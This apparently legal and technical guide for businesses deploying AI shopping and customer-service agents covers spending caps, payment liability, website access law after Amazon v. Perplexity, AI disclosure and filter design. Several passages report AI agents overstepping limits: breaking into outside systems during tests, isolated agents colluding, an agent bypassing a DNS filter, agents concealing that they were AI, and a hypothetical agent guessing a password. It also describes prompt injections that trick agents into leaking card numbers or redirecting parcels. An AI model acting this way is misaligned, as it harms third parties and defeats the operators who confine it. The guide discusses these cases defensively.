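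Outside trading, no general rule in the United States or the EU requires a business to cap what its agent spends. The AI Act will require a stop button or similar procedure from December 2027, but only for high-risk systems. A company listed in the United States must keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that payments follow management's authorisation. A cap is an obvious way to provide that assurance, but the law does not prescribe one. A duty to limit an agent is more likely to come from a contract, such as OpenAI's requirement that customers set appropriate limits on agents.

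The law on unauthorised payments will not usually make up for a missing cap either. In the United States, Regulation E protects people against unauthorised transfers, but only from accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover the retailer's $202,500. Because its own software sent the money, the retailer would have to ask up to 1,350 customers to return it, relying on the general law of mistaken payments.

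### When a customer hands an agent the means to pay

Consumers have more protection, but they lose much of it when they give someone else access to their accounts. Suppose a customer gives a shopping assistant her debit card and asks it to buy one $85 lamp, and it orders ten for $850.

If a thief had used the card, Regulation E would limit her loss. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she would owe at most $50 if she told her bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and usually at most $500 if she told it later. If an unauthorized transfer appeared on her statement and she didn't report it within 60 days, she could owe more for transfers made after that.

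The rule is different for transfers made by her own assistant. Under the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it her card or code. Under an official comment, if a family member or co-worker, for example, exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. She would therefore owe the whole $850.

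It is uncertain how this applies to software, because the regulation defines a person as a human being or an organisation. A customer might argue that the exception therefore cannot cover an AI agent. But if the agent is only her tool, she made the transfer herself, and it was not unauthorised. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the exception probably applies, because she gave that company her card. She probably bears the loss on any of these readings, unless the shop takes the lamps back. The Consumer Bankers Association also warned in January 2026 that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. It has an interest in saying so, because its members would otherwise pay for some of those mistakes, but the text of the regulation supports the warning.

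Fraud can change the result. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorised when a third party makes it with credentials obtained by deception. If hidden instructions on a web page tricked the assistant into revealing the card number and a thief used it, the customer would have a good case for the lower limits. If the instructions tricked the assistant into paying the thief directly, her case would be weaker, because the assistant she authorised made the payment.

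Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law-firm note, explains that a credit card payment counts as authorised if the person making it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, the cardholder can dispute a purchase that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The seller may then bear the cost of another company's faulty agent.

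The EU's current payment services directive, PSD2, treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with her provider, as Ashurst points out. The provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer usually bears at most €50 of the loss from a stolen card. But a customer who agreed to let an assistant pay for her may have consented in the agreed form to a purchase she never wanted. PSD2 also gives her a right to a refund of some payments initiated through the seller, if she had not approved an exact amount and the sum was more than she could reasonably expect. That right could help with the ten lamps, though it was not written for agents.

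EU legislators have agreed on replacement rules. Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms* reports that under the agreement, a payment counts as unauthorised if a fraudster initiates or changes it. That wording could cover a hidden instruction that redirects an agent's payment, which would put an EU customer in a better position than an American one. It would not cover an honest mistake such as ordering ten lamps. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* reports that payment providers, such as banks, will also have to offer spending limits and blocking features, but this would not oblige the retailer to cap its own agent. When the deal was announced, Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the texts formally.

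Regulators had said little about agents in particular by late 2026. Osborne Clarke notes that the EU has no separate regime for agent payments and that guidance may follow. In the United Kingdom, Freshfields (2026) found no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggested an analogy with the British rules that usually require banks to reimburse customers tricked into sending money to fraudsters. In July, HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026), so the liability question was still open that autumn.

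For companies that offer customers an agent that can make payments, Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), another law-firm note, recommends turning the customer's consent into limits that the system applies, such as a maximum amount, approved payees, a frequency, an end date and an immediate stop function. A $100 limit typed into the assistant's settings may not change who bears the loss under Regulation E. But if the customer had given the agent a separate card with a $100 limit, the bank would have declined the $850 order.

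## Limiting which systems and websites the agent may enter

A separate card with a $100 limit works because it lets the assistant spend less than its owner can, and an operator can limit logins in the same way. The retailer's agent already reads the courier's public tracking page. Suppose a manager wants it to log in to the retailer's business account with the courier to find out why a parcel is late. The same login would also let the agent redirect parcels, book collections and see every customer's address. The account runs on the courier's computers, and the courier may not want software using it.

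### Giving the agent its own login

Pasting an employee's password into the system prompt is the quickest way to connect the agent, but a shopper might trick the model into revealing the password in a reply. The courier's logs would also attribute everything the agent did to that employee, and the retailer could not shut the agent out without shutting her out too.

A safer arrangement gives the agent its own login, which the retailer stores in software outside the model. When the model requests a parcel's status, the software adds the password and sends the request to the courier. The model never receives the password, so it cannot repeat it. The software should also confirm that the parcel belongs to the customer in the conversation. Otherwise anyone who guesses a parcel number could get a stranger's address.

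The login should carry only the permissions that the task needs, a principle that engineers call least privilege. To explain a delivery delay, the agent only needs to read tracking records. If it follows an instruction planted in a delivery note to send a $600 table to a new address, the courier's system rejects the request because this login cannot redirect parcels. Some companies offer only one kind of login, which carries every permission. The retailer's software can then pass on only tracking requests, but a thief who stole the password would have every permission.

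Access should also expire. If the software exchanges the password for a temporary code that lasts 15 minutes, a code that leaks into a log soon stops working. The agent's permission itself should have an end date too, perhaps 90 days ahead, when a named employee decides whether the agent still needs the login.

A list of permitted websites belongs in the network software that carries all the agent's traffic, for the same reason that the refund limit belongs in front of the payment system. Each entry should give the exact host, because a rule that admits any address containing the courier's name would also admit a fake site that uses the name. The software also has to check every redirect, since a permitted page can send the agent to a forbidden one.

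Finally, the agent can identify itself. Browsers send each website a user-agent string, a short text that names the software making the request. An agent can put its own name there, and the site can then admit it, slow it down or refuse it. Anyone can fake the text, so a separate login or a cryptographic signature is better proof. Identification also makes an agent easy to block, and Amazon and the AI company Perplexity went to court partly over this.

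### When the user agrees and the site objects

The main American law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986 to deal with hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a company that sues must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information by doing so, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Protected computers include those used in interstate commerce, which covers almost any website. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same provision.

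The statute does not specify whose authorisation counts when the account belongs to one party and the computer to another. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered this question in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a rival social network and, with the consent of Facebook's users, sent messages through Facebook. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their own pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers.

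Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) recounts later rulings that narrowed the statute. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his department's policy restricted only his purpose. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may or may not enter a given part of a system. The Court did not decide whether contract terms can close a gate or only technical barriers can. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from a website is not access without authorisation.

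### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Suppose a shopper asks the Assistant to find a lamp on Amazon. Her browser fetches a page from Amazon, and the Assistant sends a screenshot of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as which button to press. The Assistant carries out the instruction in her browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out these steps as the court described them.

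Amazon told Perplexity, both before and after Comet's release, that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the core of the dispute was Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that an agent was at work. The string would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon did block the Assistant at first. In November 2025, it sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California statute, the CDAFA. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep agents out because they do not look at advertising.

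On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She relied on *Power Ventures* and found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it while Perplexity appealed (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

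At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. He added that much of the case depended on choosing the right analogy, according to Stockopedia. The court chose a different analogy when it lifted the injunction on 4 August.

Following *Van Buren*, the court defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's, since they never communicated with them. Amazon argued that Perplexity had entered through the Assistant, because Perplexity's servers directed every step. The court answered that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The shopper was the person using the tool, so she, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon. Perplexity did not enter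 merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Two further arguments supported this reading. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. And if Perplexity were breaking in, its customers could face prosecution for helping it. The court did not overrule *Power Ventures*. It observed that the judges in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on authorisation.

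The CDAFA claim failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. The court said the question was still which person accessed the computer or caused the access. This part of the opinion is less convincing, because Perplexity's servers choose the clicks that become input to Amazon's computers.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had complained that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product, but the judges expected shoppers to blame the Assistant, since they had chosen to use it. The judges also thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a young technology.

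Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the appeal decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the early evidence. The judges did not consider whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000.

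### What a website can still do

The court limited its holding to "access" under the CFAA and to this agent's dealings with Amazon, in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). It left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including tort (civil wrongs). The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

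Breaking those terms can be expensive. After hiQ won its argument under the CFAA, the trial court found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban. Ropes & Gray cite this outcome as proof that claims outside the CFAA remain viable. A website might also sue for trespass to chattels (interference with its property, here its servers), interference with its contracts, unfair competition or copyright infringement.

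A site can enforce its terms by closing accounts instead of suing. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers whose agents breach those terms, though Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, finds no sign in the record that it has closed any. If the courier closed the retailer's account, that would be worse for the retailer than a lawsuit, because it could not ship through that courier until it opened another account.

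Websites can also block agents by technical means, but the law on agents that get round a block is uncertain. Wu, a lawyer who favours a narrow CFAA, argues that Amazon's block did not lower the gate in the *Van Buren* sense, because the shopper's password still worked and Amazon objected only to her choice of software. This reading is reasonable, but the Supreme Court has not adopted it. An operator that disguises its agent after a block also gives the site evidence that the operator knew the agent was unwelcome.

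Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, argues that if contract terms could close off any website, people would risk liability whenever they failed to check whether a visit was allowed. But he also says that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that websites need some legal power to repel hostile traffic.

### An agent on the operator's own servers

The ruling helps companies that make agents for other people, but it does much less for a company that uses an agent for its own business. When the retailer's agent visits the courier, the retailer is the user, so by the court's reasoning the retailer accesses the courier's computers. The location of the agent's software hardly matters here, as the table shows.

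| Where the agent works | Computer that contacts the site | Who probably "accesses" it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser on a shopper's computer, as with Comet | The shopper's | The shopper |
| Same browser on the computer of a retailer's employee | The retailer's | The retailer, through its employee |
| Virtual computer run by the model provider for the retailer | The provider's | The retailer, and perhaps the provider |
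| The retailer's own server | The retailer's | The retailer |

The law on the third row is unsettled. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, works on its own virtual computer, not in the user's browser. The Ninth Circuit expressly did not decide whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself entered the site. Cooley conclude that agents carry more risk if their traffic does not pass through the user's computer, and Wilson Sonsini advise developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and other companies' websites.

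Wu thinks the location of the software is a poor test, since providers are moving agents onto their own machines. He would ask whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent does what the user asked would be presumed to share the user's permission, but would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes. This would treat similar agents alike wherever they ran. But it would not help the retailer much, because an agent can only share the permission the retailer has, and the courier can withdraw that permission.

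Authorisation is therefore the retailer's main concern. If its agent reads the courier's public tracking page, *hiQ* gives the retailer a good defence under the CFAA. If the agent enters a password-protected account after the courier has refused access in writing, the courier can rely on *Power Ventures*. In the intermediate case, the account still works but the courier's terms prohibit automated tools. The Ninth Circuit held in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018) that downloading permitted data by a prohibited method did not violate the CDAFA, which favours the retailer, but the courier could still sue for breach of contract.

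Other countries also criminalise unauthorised access to computers. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the intruder infringes a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is an offence only if the person knew it was unauthorised. In both places, the retailer's legal position would be much worse if the courier had refused access.

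### Break-ins by developers' own agents

In 2026 several agents entered outside systems without permission while their developers were testing or training them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

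None of these was a customer's deployment, and a shop's refund agent is very unlikely to attack anyone. But the failures are instructive because the developers believed they had confined the agents. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. An operator should have an engineer try to reach a forbidden site from the agent's own environment, by several routes, before relying on its list.

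### Proving that someone intended the entry

The CFAA applies only to intentional access, and it can be hard to connect an agent's conduct to any person's intention. At the hearing in Amazon's case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, notes that the court never had to answer because it treated the Assistant as a tool that users operate.

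If a manager tells the retailer's agent to log in after the courier has refused, she clearly intends the entry. Suppose instead that a shopper asks about a parcel while the public page is down, and the agent tries the order number as a password on the courier's staff portal and gets in. Nobody at the retailer asked for that, so a CFAA claim would probably fail. If an employee then reads the log and leaves the agent running, a second entry looks deliberate. Refusing to read the logs doesn't protect the retailer, since American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

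AB 316 stops the retailer from blaming the AI's autonomy, but the courier would still have to prove whatever intent or knowledge its claim requires. The courier might do better with a negligence claim, which depends on whether a careful company would have prevented the entry. Ayres and Balkin, two law professors whom Wu cites, argue for judging companies that use AI by objective standards of this kind, because the software has no intentions to examine.

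The AI Agent Accountability Act, the Hawley and Murphy bill on agents that hack into other systems, would also raise this problem. Its effect would depend heavily on the state of mind it requires. If prosecutors had to prove that a person intended the break-in, they would face the same difficulty as now. A standard of recklessness or negligence would reach operators that set no limits. The Act was still a bill when Dickinson Wright wrote in November, and a member will have to reintroduce it unless both houses pass it before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

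### Deciding whether the agent may log in to the courier's site

The manager should first write to the courier: "We would like our customer-service software to read tracking records for our own parcels through a separate login. Please confirm that your terms allow this." She can then work through these questions.

| Question | Go ahead if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent need to log in at all? | The public page and any data feed the courier offers to software lack the information | Use the public page or the feed |
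| Whose account is it? | The retailer's own | Do not use a customer's or another company's login |
| Do the courier's terms allow automated access? | They do, or the courier has agreed in writing | Wait for written agreement |
| Has the courier objected, by letter or by blocking the agent? | No, or it has since withdrawn the objection | Stop at once, and do not disguise the agent |
| What can the login do? | Only read tracking records | Ask for a narrower login, or have software pass on tracking requests only |
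| Where is the password? | In software outside the model | Move it before launch |
| Does the agent identify itself truthfully? | Yes | Correct the user-agent string |
| Can the agent accept new terms or open accounts? | No, because software blocks both | Add the block, since its click on "I agree" could bind the retailer |
| Who can cut off access? | A named employee, on the day the courier complains | Appoint one, and give the courier her address |
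| When does access end? | On a fixed date, unless she renews it | Set one |

A bad answer to any of the first four questions should stop the project, even if the retailer has built the rest well. The retailer can fix problems with the other six itself, usually within a few days. If the courier never replies, the agent should use only the public tracking page and pass questions it can't answer from there to an employee who can log in.

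## Limiting what the agent may say

The retailer will also want some control over what the agent writes to customers, which the checks on payments and logins do not provide, for example to stop it arguing about politics or revealing what the retailer pays its suppliers. Most such restrictions are lawful. A shop may limit its agent to discussing household goods, just as it may tell its telephone staff not to discuss football. But the law requires some statements, prohibits others, and protects some conversations from the operator's interference.

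### Topic filters, personas and confidentiality instructions

A topic filter keeps the conversation on chosen subjects. It can be a line in the system prompt or a classifier that examines the customer's message, the agent's draft reply, or both. If the retailer blocks incoming messages that contain the word "cancel", the model never receives the customer's request, so its training and prompt can't help her. A stock reply such as "I can't help with that here, but our staff can, on this number" still gives her a way to get help, unlike a chat that simply ends.

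A persona is the name (such as Lumi), tone and picture that the operator gives the agent. It is usually harmless unless it implies that the agent is a person or has a qualification.

A confidentiality instruction tells the agent not to reveal something, often the system prompt. A runtime check can compare each draft reply with the secret text and block copied passages, but it will miss a paraphrase or a translation. If the prompt states that an $85 lamp costs the retailer $31, some customer will eventually extract the figure. The agent doesn't need that figure to answer questions about orders, so the retailer should leave it out of the prompt. Lumi may decline to share its instructions, but it should not claim to have none.

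### Saying that it is an AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires the retailer's agent to disclose that it is an AI. The exception for obvious cases does not apply to a shop's agent, since the European Commission lists helpdesk chatbots among the systems that must still disclose. Its guidelines also list methods that are insufficient on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions, a general statement that the website uses AI, and the bare word "assistant". The notice "Our assistant can approve refunds of up to $150" therefore needs to begin "Our AI assistant" if it is to disclose the AI as well as state the refund limit. Otherwise, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a summary page, leaves the choice of method to the provider.

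One prominent notice before the first exchange that the agent is an AI is usually enough. The guidelines call for reminders where people are more likely to be misled, such as in complaints handling, which is much of what the retailer's agent does. The agent must also say what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused.

Agents should also tell outsiders on whose behalf they act. If the retailer's agent emails a clerk at the courier about a lost parcel, the email should state at the top that an AI wrote it for the retailer. This duty doesn't apply if the agent only exchanges data with the courier's software, or if an employee properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it herself. It still applies if an employee could review the draft but doesn't.

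No general federal statute in the United States requires a shop's chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, so state laws matter more, and they vary greatly in scope. California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), covers companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems with a natural language interface that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human features and sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The operator must give clear notice that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human.

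The statute exempts a bot used only for customer service, a company's own operations, technical help, in-house research, or help with productivity and the analysis of source material. It also excludes video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to produce an emotional response. A shop's agent needs the first exclusion because a modern language model can probably do most of what the definition describes. If the retailer added a mode in which Lumi asked shoppers about their day and kept them company, the agent would no longer be used only for customer service.

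New York's companion law has a slightly narrower definition because it refers to a system's memory of the user and to unprompted emotional questions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that SB 243 requires neither. Other states' laws are much broader. According to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly accessible conversational AI service that primarily simulates human conversation, even if it wasn't designed as a companion. A shop could argue that its agent primarily processes orders, but it should read each statute's exclusions before relying on that argument.

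Some laws clearly cover ordinary customer service. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) applies to any trade with consumers and has no exemption for customer service. California's older bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to deceive someone online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. The table combines these with the state laws compared in Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*.

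| Law | Does it cover a shop's customer-service agent? | When the agent must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | At the latest at the first interaction, and when asked |
| California SB 243 | No, if the agent is used only for customer service | If a reasonable person would be misled |
| California's 2019 bot law | Yes, when it sells | Before it misleads anyone about being a bot in order to sell |
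| Maine | Yes | If a reasonable consumer might be misled |
| Utah | Yes | When a consumer clearly asks; without being asked in higher-risk dealings such as health, legal or financial services |
| New York, Connecticut and, from 1 January 2027, Washington | Generally not, since these laws cover companions | At the start and every three hours, though New York needs no more than one notice a day |

One notice can satisfy all the laws that cover the retailer: "You are chatting with Lumi, an AI assistant acting for the shop." Ordinary code, rather than the agent, should display it, because some agents have concealed that they were AI in tests. The code can also repeat the notice when a customer opens a complaint. In Utah, a business can avoid penalties if its AI discloses that it is AI at the start of the conversation and throughout.

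### When a user speaks of suicide

SB 243 bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must provide for a notice that refers users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The operator must publish the protocol on its website and, from 1 July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and for legal fees.

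California has since added stricter rules for children through SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

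Adam's Law requires operators to establish users' ages or treat everyone as a child. As National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains, an operator that admits children needs a crisis protocol with referrals and specified steps for a credible and imminent threat. If it notifies a parent of such a threat, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. The law keeps the exemption for customer service.

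New York already requires companion chatbots to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Oregon and Washington will have similar requirements from 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Eichen and Leong describe controls on self-harm as typical of the newer state laws, including the four with the widest scope, so this duty may also apply to a shop's agent.

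The retailer's agent will probably encounter customers in crisis even where no statute applies. If a customer disputing a refund writes, "Keep the money, I won't be around to spend it," a topic filter limited to household goods may return "I can only help with orders." An output filter that blocks the word "suicide" may delete a reply containing a hotline number. The retailer should run the crisis check before the topic filter and exempt the crisis reply from later filters. That reply should be fixed text with the hotline number for the customer's country (988 in the United States), and the software should alert a trained employee. The check should be sensitive because a false alarm does very little harm.

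### Claims the agent must not make

A persona's title alone can be illegal. California's AB 489 prohibits chatbots from implying that they hold a licence to practise a health care profession. Nevada goes further and bars providers from programming a chatbot to suggest that it can provide professional mental or behavioural health care. Tennessee prohibits companies from advertising that their AI can act as a qualified mental health professional. Illinois restricts therapy services in a similar way, and Morrison Foerster describes a Maine law against offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it.

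These laws are more relevant to shops than their subject suggests. The retailer might rename its agent "Nurse Lumi" to sell pillows, or instruct it to answer "as a sleep therapist would". A shop assistant who knows the pillows is the safer persona. A filter on the agent's replies can catch phrases such as "as a therapist, I", but it won't check the product name, welcome message or advertising, so an employee should review those.

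The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices such claims under its general power against deception. It treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. In 2025 the FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service performed as well as a human one. The company paid $193,000 and may not claim without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

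Misstatements about consumers' rights are riskier for a shop, because its agent routinely discusses those rights. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the United Kingdom, says a business is as responsible for its agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. The agent must answer accurately about prices, products and rights, and avoid misleading customers "both through what they do and do not say". The business should test the agent before launch, have someone with suitable experience review its conversations regularly, and correct problems quickly. The CMA can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may force it to compensate customers.

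The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes, but the statutes behind it are. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has the same two parts, and it expressly covers false statements about a consumer's right to a replacement or refund. If Lumi tells a customer in Madrid that sale items cannot be returned, the retailer has made a false statement about her rights, even though the system prompt contained the correct rule.

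### Routes to cancel or withdraw

EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. Since 19 June 2026, online shops must provide an electronic withdrawal function, which ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* describes as clear, easy to find and easy to use. According to Mondaq, the customer first selects "withdraw from contract here", or an equally clear phrase, and then "confirm withdrawal". Hogan Lovells summarise the purpose as making withdrawal no more burdensome than buying.

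The retailer should keep this function outside the chat. If customers could reach it only by asking Lumi, an outage or a mistaken topic filter would cut off access, and the function would not be easy to find. Lumi should link to it when a customer asks to cancel or return something.

Blocking her message would not necessarily stop the withdrawal either. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026) stresses that the button adds to the existing ways to withdraw, and under the directive any unequivocal statement will do. "I've changed my mind, please cancel the lamp" probably counts even if she types it into a chat and the filter replies that it can only help with products. She has to prove that she sent the message, but a screenshot could be enough. The retailer would then owe her a refund within 14 days, although it may wait until she returns the lamp or proves she has sent it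 back. An operator that filters such messages therefore loses track of refunds it owes.

US law gives consumers no general right to withdraw from an online purchase. For subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's broader "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025, so the agency relied on the Act and on its power against deception. In September, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. If the retailer sold light bulbs by subscription, telling its agent to offer three discounts before cancelling would invite the same complaint about making it hard to cancel.

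### Reviews, reports to regulators and talk about pay

The American laws against silencing people were written for contracts and for employers' conduct, and their application to a filter is largely untested.

The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in a form contract that forbid or penalise honest reviews. A form contract has standard terms that the customer had no real chance to negotiate. A system prompt is not a contract with the customer, so the instruction "do not discuss reviews" probably falls outside the Act. But if Lumi offers every customer with a complaint $50 for agreeing not to post a review, and cannot change the terms, the agreement looks very much like a form contract. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, forbids a business that suppresses negative reviews from presenting the reviews on its site as all or most of those it received. If the retailer's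 agent collects reviews and a filter for "negative tone" discards the one-star ones, the retailer breaks this rule by presenting the rest as all or most of its reviews.

Suppose the retailer also gives its employees an internal assistant. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to take "any action" to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. That wording is broad enough to include a filter, and the SEC has enforced the rule against privately held companies. A filter that only declines to discuss securities law hardly impedes an employee who can find the SEC's website in seconds. An assistant that replies "You must take accounting concerns to our legal department first" is much riskier. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over forms that required witnesses in internal investigations to get the legal department's permission before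 discussing the investigations, although the SEC had found no case in which KBR stopped anyone from reporting. The EU's whistleblower directive requires member states to penalise people who hinder reports. Neither the SEC rule nor the directive mentions software.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers, unionized or not, when they act together over pay and conditions, and managers may not interfere. An employee who asks a chatbot about wages is not obviously acting together with anyone, so the chatbot's refusal to answer may be lawful. The National Labor Relations Board held in 2019 that employers may restrict non-work use of their systems if they do not discriminate against protected activity. Under that rule, an employer could probably limit an assistant to questions about orders, but probably could not let it chat about football while refusing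 to discuss unions.

Two designs would be worse than a refusal. If the assistant says that company policy forbids employees to compare salaries, the employer has stated a rule that it may not lawfully impose. If the filter sends a manager any message that mentions a union, the employer may be unlawfully monitoring its employees. A safe stock reply is "I only handle order questions. You are free to discuss pay with colleagues and to contact any government agency."

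### Filters that discriminate

A filter can unintentionally treat groups of customers differently. Sap, Card, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, found that models rated sentences as more toxic or negative when they mentioned disabilities. Both studies predate current models, which may do better, but each operator has to establish that for its own filter.

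Topic filters create a similar problem even when customers use no offensive language. If the retailer's filter blocks medical subjects, its agent may say how much weight a shower chair holds but refuse to say whether the chair is stable enough for someone with multiple sclerosis. The filter may also stop a customer who explains that she cannot photograph a broken lamp because she is blind.

The retailer can measure this with pairs of messages that differ only in dialect or in whether they mention a disability. Suppose it tests 500 pairs, and the filter stops 10 of the plain messages (2%) and 35 of the versions that mention a disability (7%). If 1,500 conversations a month mention a disability, the filter stops about 105 of them instead of 30. Those 75 extra stops would barely change the overall error rate, because the retailer has 38,500 other conversations a month.

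The legal consequences differ by place and by group:

| Place | Race or ethnic origin | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Race Equality Directive covers goods and services and includes unintended disadvantage, unless the business can justify it | No general EU ban on discrimination in shops, though some countries have one; online shops have had accessibility duties since June 2025 |
| Great Britain | The Equality Act 2010 covers unintended disadvantage unless justified | The same Act also requires reasonable adjustments |
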